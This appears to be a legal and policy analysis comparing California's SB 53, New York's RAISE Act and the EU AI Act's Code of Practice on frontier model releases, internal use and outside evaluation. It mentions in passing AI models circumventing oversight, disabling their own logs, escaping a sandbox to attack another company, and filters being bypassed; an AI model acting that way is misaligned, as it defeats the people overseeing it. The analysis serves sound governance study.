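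Item 7 of SB 53 is less clear about models. It refers to "internal or external parties", and a developer could argue that a model is not a party because the word normally means a person or an organisation. Item 10 partly fills this gap, since it includes the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. An agent that leaves its sandbox to attack another company without taking its weights falls outside item 7 even if a model counts as a party.

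#### The exemption for weaker models

The security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable weights, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model when a better one is free.

Comparing models is harder than the exemption implies, because a signatory's model might be worse than a downloadable rival at programming and mathematics but better at designing proteins. Someone who wanted to build a biological weapon would still have a reason to steal it. Recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the signatory should claim the exemption only if its model is inferior in every ability that matters to those risks.

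The exemption can also take effect after a theft. If hackers steal a leading model and post its weights online, those weights are publicly available for download, and every signatory with a weaker model could claim the exemption the same day. The sample framework from METR (2025) instead refers to an open-weight model "available on the market", which would arguably exclude a stolen one. The Code's wording takes precedence, and it makes some sense, since a leak helps attackers as much as a deliberate release does.

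Model weights can be sabotaged as well as stolen. A disgruntled employee could plant a hidden instruction in a weaker model that 50 million people use, and the availability of a better model would not protect those people. The exemption removes the Code's specific duties against such sabotage, but Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exemption and still requires adequate cybersecurity.

Neither state law exempts frontier models that are weaker than freely available ones. A California framework must describe how the developer secures the unreleased weights of its frontier models even if the weights of stronger models are free online, though it could truthfully say that the developer's own weights get lighter security.

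### The decision to go ahead

Item 4 of SB 53 concerns "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Making a model available to third parties counts as deployment unless the main purpose is development or evaluation (§22757.11(e)). Sending a model to an outside laboratory for testing is therefore not deployment, so a developer can do it before the review.

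The item implies that a review takes place and forms part of the decision, but it does not specify what must happen if the result is bad. New York uses the same words in §1421(1)(d), but a detailed description there should include who conducts the review, what evidence they see, and who can overrule them.

Measure 4.2 of the Code sets a procedure for deciding whether to proceed and also limits the decision itself. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable under its criteria, including the safety margin. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the same interpretation: mitigations must bring the risks to an acceptable level "before any progression". Because the measure covers development, a signatory may have to pause training as well as postpone a launch.

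If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add mitigations and assess the risks again before it continues. For example, a signatory whose cyber model fails the first assessment could offer it only to vetted security firms, strengthen monitoring, and repeat the assessment for that narrower release.

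No official has to approve the result. The signatory applies its own criteria and gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how the signatory decided to proceed (Measure 7.2). If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore not read those reasons until the public is already using the model.

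### The ban New York removed

The original RAISE Act, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (§1421(2)). It also required the developer to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk before deployment (§1421(1)(e)), and to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests.

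"Deploy" had a wider meaning than in the current law because it included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and could also ask a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release.

The first act did not define an "unreasonable" risk. In American negligence law, deciding whether a risk is unreasonable usually means weighing the probability and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. A developer could probably have defended a release by pointing to the model's benefits, such as helping hospitals find security flaws. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which sets out how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, doesn't mention benefits.

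When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the part of her memorandum that appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she calls the agreed changes "certain clarifications" and says they would add published frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but she doesn't mention that they would remove the ban.

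The rewritten act, in the New York State Senate's text, omits the ban, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the injunction and the duty to keep repeatable test records. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%.

The ban may have been in force for about a week. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she signed the rewrite on 27 March.

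Her complaint about specificity was reasonable, because a company facing a $10 million penalty should be able to tell what the law forbids. But the legislature could have defined an unreasonable risk more precisely instead of deleting the ban. The rewritten act also leaves some terms undefined, such as a "material" risk, but this matters less because those terms mostly affect what a company must describe, not whether it may release a product.

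### Releasing a model after a bad review

A hypothetical developer's model has reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Specialists get past the filters in 30 of 150 attempts, and the company's safety committee concludes in writing that the safeguards are inadequate. The chief executive reads the conclusion, notes that a competitor will launch next week, has both points recorded in the minutes and releases the model to the public.

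In California, the company has done what item 4 describes, because it reviewed the safeguards as part of its decision. SB 53 does not itself forbid the release. Whether the company has broken the law depends on the sentence in its framework that deals with such reviews:

- **"The committee reviews the safeguards before each release, and the chief executive considers its findings."** The company has complied.
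- **"We will not release a model above the threshold until the committee finds its safeguards adequate."** The release is a violation, because the company has failed to comply with its own framework.
- **"We will not do so unless the chief executive determines that the benefits outweigh the risks."** The company has probably broken this promise too, since the minutes mention a competitor but no such determination.

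A late change to the bill cut the maximum penalty for the second and third versions from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

The company must also be careful about what it tells the public. If it announces that its safeguards "effectively prevent misuse", the minutes would be strong evidence that the statement was materially false, and a chief executive who had read the committee's conclusion could not rely on the good-faith exception. Saying nothing about how well the safeguards work would be safer. The company could argue that the committee's opinion of the filters is a review of mitigations, not one of the risk assessments that its transparency report must summarise. That argument would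 fail if the framework treated the filter tests as part of the risk assessment. Even if it succeeded, a summary that described the filters but left out their failure rate might mislead readers.

A member of the safety team could report the release to the attorney general even if the release did not violate the framework. California's whistleblower protection also covers a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (§1107.1(a)(1) of the Labor Code).

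The attorney general could also rely on other laws, as he did against OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. A company would find it hard to deny knowing that its safeguards were inadequate if it had recorded this in its own minutes.

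New York's rewritten law also permits the release unless the framework forbids it. The main difference is that the first sentence above might have too little detail to satisfy the act, because it doesn't explain how the chief executive handles an adverse finding. A compliant framework might have to state that the chief executive can release a model against the committee's advice. Customers and journalists could then ask about that power before anyone used it.

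Under the original RAISE Act, the attorney general would have had a good case against the release whatever the framework contained. The committee's conclusion would not have proved the release unlawful, because a company's internal standard might be stricter than the law's. But the company would have had to explain why the risk was reasonable when its own experts thought the safeguards inadequate, and the competitor's launch date would have been a weak justification.

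A signatory to the Code cannot release the model, because its recorded review does not make the risk acceptable. It could argue that the filters missed an internal target but still left the risk acceptable. It would have to justify this to the AI Office in detail, including the 20% failure rate and the safety margin. It could also relax its criteria before launch, but then it would have to record how and why it changed the Framework and give the AI Office the new version.

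The release would also breach the signatory's Framework, which must contain the criteria for accepting risks. The Commission would still have to base any fine on Article 55. That article would also apply to a company that had not signed the Code, but Measure 4.2's explicit ban would not.

### Should the law forbid dangerous releases?

Supporters of a legal ban can point out that if two companies ignore the same bad review, the state laws penalise only the one that had promised to wait. A ban would apply to both and would also help a cautious company that fears losing customers to a faster rival.

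Disclosure can also come too late. California and New York let a developer publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so outside experts have no time to object beforehand. A company that controls access can correct a mistake by adding a filter or switching the model off, but once it has published the weights it cannot retrieve downloaded copies, and the power to order a recall is of little use.

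The Hugging Face break-in has strengthened calls for stricter duties. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said it was a mistake to choose a narrower law than SB 1047. But the incident is weak evidence for a ban on release, because it happened during a test. New York's original ban would probably not have applied, since its definition of "deploy" excluded evaluating a model. The incident is better evidence for a rule like Measure 4.2, which also covers development.

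Opponents of a ban argue that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to say which releases are unreasonable. A court would usually decide after something had gone wrong, when the danger looked more obvious than it had before. Companies might then withhold useful models out of caution. Withholding a biology model from the public would keep it from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. The Code's recital (f) encourages targeted safeguards that preserve beneficial uses, but acknowledges that they take more effort to develop.

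A ban might also make internal reviews less honest. If a finding of "inadequate" can block a launch and later become evidence in court, managers will press reviewers to choose a milder word. The false-statement rules already create some of this pressure, but a ban would create more. The Code counters this pressure by requiring signatories to test their safeguards and document the results, so that a reassuring conclusion has to be consistent with the evidence, but this works only if someone at the AI Office checks.

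The arguments for a ban are strongest for models with published weights, because the company cannot undo a mistaken release. They are weaker when a company releases a model gradually to vetted users and can withdraw it within minutes. In that case, disclosure combined with a regulator's power to intervene may prevent most of the harm with less burden than a ban. Neither state law gives a regulator that power, so the case for relying on disclosure is weaker in California and New York than in the EU.

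A legislature could avoid much of the vagueness by forbidding a developer to release a model while its own reviewers consider the safeguards inadequate. Courts would not have to decide what risk is reasonable, and the company in the example would clearly have broken the law. But the decision would depend entirely on reviewers the company employs, so the rule would need outside testers who could contradict them.

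## Use of models inside the company

A ban on risky releases would not apply to a model that only the developer's staff can use, yet such a model can cause severe harm. Thieves can steal its weights as soon as training produces them. The other main dangers depend on what the developer does with the model.

One risk is automated research. If a model writes code, designs experiments and helps to train its successors, the successors' abilities may grow faster than staff can test them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) summarises the fear that people would be unable to understand, audit or control the resulting technology.

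A model may also act against its developer's controls, for example by switching off the logs of its own actions. This is easier inside the company than outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to read the company's code, launch training runs and direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot is normally permitted to do.

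### Evidence of use before release

Developers disclose little about their internal use of models, and mostly after that use has happened. In a May 2026 version of his commentary, Pistillo gives several examples from their system cards. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before release, and OpenAI's staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5.

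Only the GPT-4 example gives a length of time, and it is more than three years old. The newer examples show that use before release is normal at both companies, but not how many people used the models or what the models were allowed to do.

There is better evidence of how much developers rely on AI in general. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. That figure does not separate released models from unreleased ones. They also cite OpenAI's goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

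### Items 4 and 10 of the state laws

Two of the ten items in SB 53 concern internal use. Item 4, on reviewing safeguards before deployment, also applies when a developer decides to use a model "extensively internally". Item 10 covers "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of frontier models, including risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (§22757.12(a)(10), in AGORA's copy). New York has the same items in §1421(1)(d) and (j).

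A framework might address item 10 by specifying which permissions a model can have, who approves them, and how the company monitors the model's use of them. It also has to cover helpful-only versions, because a frontier model still counts as one after its refusals are removed.

Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the computing power, the length of use or the model's permissions. Suppose 30 researchers run 10,000 copies of one model, which can launch training runs, while 6,000 employees use another to summarise their emails. Only the email model is in extensive use if the test is the number of users, but the research model qualifies if the test is computing power or permissions.

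The meaning of "extensively" determines when item 4 applies. A developer that measures this by number of users could write a framework that lets the research model run for months before anyone reviews its safeguards. The developer would still have to address the model under item 10, which does not contain the word "extensively", but item 10 does not mention a review before use begins. In New York, a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles this decision should probably include the developer's definition of extensive use.

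Item 4 also depends on somebody deciding to use the model extensively. If use spreads from team to team, as it apparently did with Opus 4.6, there may be no such decision. A careful framework would require one at a set point, such as when the model gets its 500th user or first gets permission to change training code.

Neither law treats automated research as a catastrophic risk in itself. It matters only if it could lead to a listed type of incident, such as a model evading control and causing mass casualties. A company could therefore argue that its framework need not discuss how fast its models are improving one another. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to respond to the prospect of AI fully automating AI research. Appendix 1.4(2) of the Code addresses the issue more directly by listing "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible cause of loss of control.

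### Summaries for the state

A large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally (§22757.12(d)). The summaries are due every three months unless the developer follows another reasonable schedule.

The two states differ on who chooses that schedule. In California, the developer sets it and only has to notify the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the developer may request a schedule, but it must be "agreed upon by the office" (§1422(2)(a), in the New York State Senate's text). METR's summary of the laws describes California's alternative schedule as "arranged with" the state, which suggests a negotiation that the statute does not require.

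A company could therefore tell California that it will report once a year. If officials thought that was too slow for a model that changes every week, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the schedule was not "reasonable". In New York, the office could reject the schedule, and the company would have to keep reporting every three months.

The word "any" leaves a further gap, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Neither law sets how often a developer must assess internal use. But if a developer commits to quarterly assessments in its framework, skipping one breaks that commitment.

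According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late changes to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. Developers file these summaries through a portal on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read them, and they are exempt from California's public records law (§22757.13(b) and (f)).

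New York also keeps the summaries confidential, but its office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general (§1422(5)). California's equivalent provision, §22757.13(e), covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention the summaries. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, may therefore have to ask for them.

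New York's confidentiality clause appears to contain a drafting error. §1422(6) exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in §1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court would probably reject that argument because the legislature's intention is clear.

Kwon and Casper object that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. They also note that neither law specifies which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reports. A developer that updates its research model every week will use about 13 versions between quarterly summaries. When a model is released, users, outside researchers and competitors may notice a problem that the developer has missed or concealed, but they can't examine an internal model. Kwon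 and Casper contrast these rules with the oversight of nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and of drug trials, whose protocols the regulator sees before testing begins.

Developers have some good reasons to want lighter rules for internal use. They know who their users are and can withdraw a model at once, though this is less reassuring if the danger is that the model will evade its controls. A detailed account of how a model speeds up research would also be valuable to a competitor, but that supports confidentiality, which both states already provide, more than it supports withholding test data from officials.

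### "Use" in the Code

The Code (Samwald et al.) defines "use" as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", so internal use counts. When writing their Frameworks, Signatories must take into account the models they are using (Measure 1.1). They must also assess and mitigate risks "along the entire model lifecycle". Under recital (a), this includes development before a model reaches the market.

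The most demanding duties apply later. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and Measure 7.7 requires the Model Report by the time the model is placed there. The company must also do a full assessment when certain events undermine an existing Model Report, but normally no such report exists before a first release.

Suppose a signatory finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to its researchers on 8 March and releases it on 1 September. Before September, the signatory must run lighter evaluations at the trigger points in its Framework and apply any mitigations the results show are needed. It can leave the full assessment until just before the release. The Model Report must describe how the signatory has used the model, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models (Measure 7.1), but the AI Office might not read that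 description until almost six months after the internal use began.

Measure 4.2's rule against proceeding while the risks are unacceptable also applies to "use", so the signatory must make some determination before 8 March of whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, that determination has to draw on the signatory's identification and analysis of the risks, which make up most of a full assessment. A signatory could argue that Measure 1.2 expressly permits lighter tests at this stage, but the words "at least" mean that a full assessment before release is only the minimum, and a model with access to training code may need one much earlier.

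### Research and internal processes in the AI Act

All of this assumes that the AI Act applies to the model. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market. For AI systems, which combine a model with other software and tools, it also covers providers that put them "into service". Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union.

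The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Article 3(63), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*).

Recital 97, in the text given by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds four points:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
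- The duties for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition should not cover models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

The second and third points conflict when a company uses a very capable model internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) resolves the conflict by excluding models with systemic risk from the internal-process exemption. It does not settle whether a research model meets the definition of a general-purpose model, which it must do to count as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk".

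### A research model that nobody sells

A hypothetical company in San Francisco has $3 billion in annual revenue, sells chatbots in America and Europe, and has signed the Code. In January 2027 it finishes a model trained with 4×10^26 operations. For a year the company uses the model only to automate its research, and nobody outside the company ever gets access to it.

SB 53 applies because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. The company's framework must cover the model's risks under item 10, and also under item 4 if the company uses the model extensively. Extensive use is hard to deny when the model runs much of the research. The framework is public, but it can state general rules without revealing that the model exists. The company does not have to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model.

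The summaries of internal-use assessments are therefore the only routine documents from which California would learn about the model's risks. The state would receive four in the year on the default schedule. Even these need not name the model, because the law does not specify what a summary must contain.

New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state (§1425). It therefore excludes a model that a company's Californian staff train and run on Californian servers, and New York might receive no information about that model. If engineers in the company's Manhattan office use the model, the company is arguably operating it in New York, in which case the same duties apply as in California.

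#### The reading that leaves the model outside EU law

The company has never placed the model on any market, so Article 2(1)(a) does not apply to it as a model. The exclusion in Article 3(63) also covers the model as long as the company uses it only for research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* somewhat supports this reading, because it refers to notifying the AI Office about models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market".

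On this reading, signing the Code makes no difference. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own, so the Code's rules on "use" do not apply to a model that is not general-purpose under the Act.

The word "before" is the weak point, because it fits a prototype meant for customers better than a permanent tool that the company never intends to sell.

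#### The reading that brings the model under EU law

Pistillo offers an argument with four steps:

1. To do research, the model needs tools, computing power and permissions, and adding these turns it into part of an AI system.
2. The company puts that system into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market.
4. From that moment it is no longer a model used "before" market placement, so the exclusion for research has ended.

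If the model also has systemic risk, the Commission's 2024 reading prevents the company from relying on the exemption for internal processes.

The company might invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a provider develops and uses only for "scientific research and development". Pistillo replies that recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He separates the two by the scale and purpose of the work, a test he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under this test, a small model trained to show how deception arises would count as scientific research, while a model that improves the training of the company's next chatbot would be product-oriented. He admits that the line is blurred, since the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and a discovery about how models work may later improve a product.

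Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes into service. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering work that people do on the model, so it would not cover research that the model itself does once in service.

The third step of Pistillo's argument is the most vulnerable because it relies on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, as he notes when discussing a different recital. The second step depends on where the company uses the system, since Article 3(11) requires use "in the Union".

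#### Which reading is better

If all the staff and servers are in California, the first reading is stronger, because the company has neither supplied the model to the Union market nor used it in the Union. Pistillo suggests that sending a system's research results to European staff could bring the company under the Act through Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems whose output is used in the Union. But the duties in Article 55 fall on providers of models, not providers of systems.

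If the company gives its engineers in Paris access, the second reading becomes at least as good as the first. Without that reading, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover weaker systems used inside a company but not the most capable ones. The Commission could also rely on its FAQ, which treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product for third parties. Using a model for research that produces the next chatbot might qualify, though the company would say it could have built the chatbot without the model. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

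| | California | New York, if the model is developed or operated there | EU, if the Act covers the model | EU, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Covers the model's risks; public | Covers them in detail; public | Takes the model into account; goes to the AI Office | No duty to cover the model |
| Report on the model | None | None | Model Report, due when the model counts as placed on the market; goes to the AI Office | None |
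| Regular summaries of internal-use assessments | To the Office of Emergency Services | To the office in the Department of Financial Services | None | None |

The AI Office might learn of the model even if the Act does not cover it. When the company releases a chatbot that is subject to the Code, it must outline in its Model Report how it intends to develop the chatbot over the next six months, "including through the use of other AI models" (Measure 7.3, point 4). The glossary defines "AI model" more broadly than "model", so the phrase includes models outside the Code. If the research model will be used to develop the chatbot's next version, the company must say so, but a high-level description is enough.

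## Assessment by outside parties

When nobody outside a company can use its model, officials have to rely on what the company tells them. Even after release, outsiders rarely see the company's tests, security or internal records unless it gives them access. Commentators use "third-party assessment" for three kinds of access. A tester examines the model, for example by trying to get it to help with a pathogen. A security reviewer examines the defences around the model's weights, perhaps by trying to break in. An auditor examines the company's records to check whether it followed its framework.

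Passing one of these assessments is weak evidence that a company would pass the others. A company can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, or keep a harmless model on badly protected servers. The table adds Illinois's SB 315 because it is the only one of these instruments that requires an annual audit.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | The Code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
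| Testing the model | Developer describes its use of third parties | Required, with two exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties, from 2028 |
| Reviewing security | No duty | Required, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate | No duty |
| Auditing compliance | No duty | No fixed duty; external assurance "as appropriate" | Required every year from 2028 |

### Would "we use none" satisfy the state laws?

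The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the use of third parties "to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of mitigations (§22757.12(a)(5)). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same requirement, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" this (§1421(1)(e)).

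A framework whose only sentence on outside assessors is "We use none" probably satisfies California's act. The act does not require a developer to hire outsiders, and doing all assessments in-house is an approach. The transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (§22757.12(c)(2)(C)), but that extent can be zero. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, and the word "whether" allows for the answer "no".

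The attorney general could reply that a developer cannot describe how it approaches "using" third parties if it never uses any. The bill's history gives this some support. According to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft required developers to describe "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties. The final version of item 5 omits extent, so a court might infer that the legislature wanted every developer to have a method for using them. But the committee's September analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers who were making the bill easier to comply with probably did not intend this deletion to require developers to hire evaluators.

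In New York, writing only "We use none" about outside assessors would probably not comply because it gives no detail, such as who made the decision, whether it covers every model and risk, or what would change it. A paragraph with these details would probably comply, even if the company never gave an outsider access to its models.

Neither law defines "third party" or requires one to be independent. A consultancy whose only client is the developer would count.

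### What the transparency report leaves out

The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish much more about outside testing, including how much time and access each outside assessor got before release, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the work or on disclosing its results. Developers' published protocols would also have had to describe how far external entities could reproduce the developers' assessments.

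Under the final act, one company might give a tester two days with the public version of a model, while another might give a tester eight weeks with a version that never refuses. Both could write that "an outside laboratory tested the model before release". The attorney general could argue that the length of a test is part of its "extent", but the act does not list duration or level of access among the report's required contents. The reports California has required since January 2026 can therefore omit the figures a reader would need to compare companies.

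The July draft would also have barred contracts that stopped outside risk assessors from reporting certain concerns to the attorney general. The final act's whistleblower provisions protect only the developer's employees who work on critical safety risks. An outside tester who believes a developer has misreported the tester's findings must rely on other laws for protection.

### Independent testing under the Code

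By default, the Code requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests (Appendix 3.5, in the text by Samwald and colleagues). This testing is part of the full assessment before the model goes on the market, so the results can affect whether the signatory treats a risk tier as reached. METR reads the Code as also requiring outside evaluation at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models.

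An evaluator is independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with safeguards such as contract terms and a conflict-of-interest policy. A fee alone can hardly count as dependence, since few evaluators could afford to work without one. But a firm that earned 80% of its income from one signatory would struggle to meet the definition, even if its staff were honest.

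Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. If they need confidential business information, they must agree to protect it.

In return, the signatory owes them the same kinds of resources as its own testing teams (Appendix 3.4):

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester who meets only refusals cannot measure what the model is able to do.
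- **Information.** Evaluators may need the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time.** The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power and engineering support.** Engineers may have to fix software bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is.

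The 20 business days are an example, not a fixed minimum. A signatory could defend allowing five days to repeat a familiar automated test, but not to run a new study of whether novices can follow a model's laboratory advice. Evaluators who could access unreleased weights may also have to pass background checks, because the duty to provide access is subject to the Code's rules on insider threats.

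Evaluators cannot veto a release. The signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable, but its Model Report must explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision (Measure 7.2). The signatory must also explain why it chose those evaluators and attach any available reports, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow (Measure 7.4). A strict confidentiality agreement might therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the Model Report, but the AI Office should still receive the findings, because Measure 7.3 separately requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks.

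### When no evaluator is available

A signatory may go ahead without outside testing if it has looked for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A signatory that follows this example and then allows 20 business days for testing needs at least eight weeks before launch, plus time to negotiate contracts.

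The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, if its own test puts a model four points below a tier and it normally accepts a margin of three, the lack of an outside assessment may be a reason to require six. In the Model Report, the signatory must also justify its use of the exception.

This exception is necessary because there may be no experts to hire, but a signatory could qualify for it by offering terms that evaluators might turn down, such as low pay or a ban on publishing. The Code does not specify what terms a signatory must offer, so the AI Office would have to judge whether the signatory had made a real attempt.

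### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The other exception covers a model that is no more dangerous than one the signatory can already treat as safe. Without it, a company would need outside testers for every cheaper or smaller version of an existing model.

The signatory first needs a "safe reference model" (Appendix 2.1). This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the model well. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, but a competitor's model qualifies only if the signatory has enough information to understand its design, abilities and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

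The new model must then meet three conditions (Appendix 2.2):

1. The signatory does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference, such as a missing filter, that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

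The comparison is separate for each risk. Suppose a company releases a large model after a full assessment and then builds a smaller one. The smaller model scores lower than the large one on biology tests (58% against 64%) but higher on hacking tests (71% against 66%). If the other conditions hold, the company can skip outside testing for biological weapons but still needs it for cyber offence.

Models from before July 2025 qualify as reference models even if no outsider tested them. This matters less each year because a new leading model will usually score far above them.

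Small increases are a bigger problem. If five successive models each score one point higher than the last, the fifth is four points above the first, though no single step looked material. A company could avoid outside testing this way if each model can serve as the reference for the next. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment", and a signatory could argue that a model which lawfully skipped outside testing has still completed it. The better reading is that it has not, because Appendix 2.2 refers to the skipped work as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. On this reading, the company must compare each of the five models with the one that outsiders tested.

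If new evidence shows that the reference model was not safe, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. It must still act under Measure 4.2 during that time if the risks are unacceptable, so the six-month period does not entitle it to keep a dangerous model on the market.

### Testing after release and the right to publish

After launch, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, both versions' written reasoning (Measure 3.5). It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

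Measure 3.5 also protects these evaluators when they publish. The signatory may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. In return, they must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
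- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure cannot let the signatory delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A method that reliably defeats a biological-weapons filter might justify a longer delay.

Appendix 3.5, which governs testing before release, has no such protection. A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in June under a strict confidentiality agreement may be unable to publish it when the model launches in July. If the laboratory then gets access under Measure 3.5, it could repeat the test on the released model and publish the new result, though the earlier agreement might still cause a dispute.

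### Security reviews

A signatory must obtain regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and only as appropriate to the risk (Appendix 4.5). A large company with its own experts in breaking into networks can therefore argue that it doesn't need outside reviews. But a company whose security team has overlooked a problem may also overestimate the team's expertise.

The state laws do not require outside security reviews either. But tight security is one way to reduce catastrophic risk, so a firm that tests whether thieves could steal the weights is assessing "the effectiveness of mitigations". If a developer uses such a firm, its framework should cover the testing under item 5 as well as item 7, on securing weights.

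### How California and New York lost their audit clauses

California's bill briefly required an annual third-party audit of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The Assembly's privacy committee added the requirement despite objections from the technology industry when it approved the bill by 9 votes to 0 on 16 July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give what it called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

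The clause lasted less than two months. The committee's analysis of 11 September lists the clause's removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

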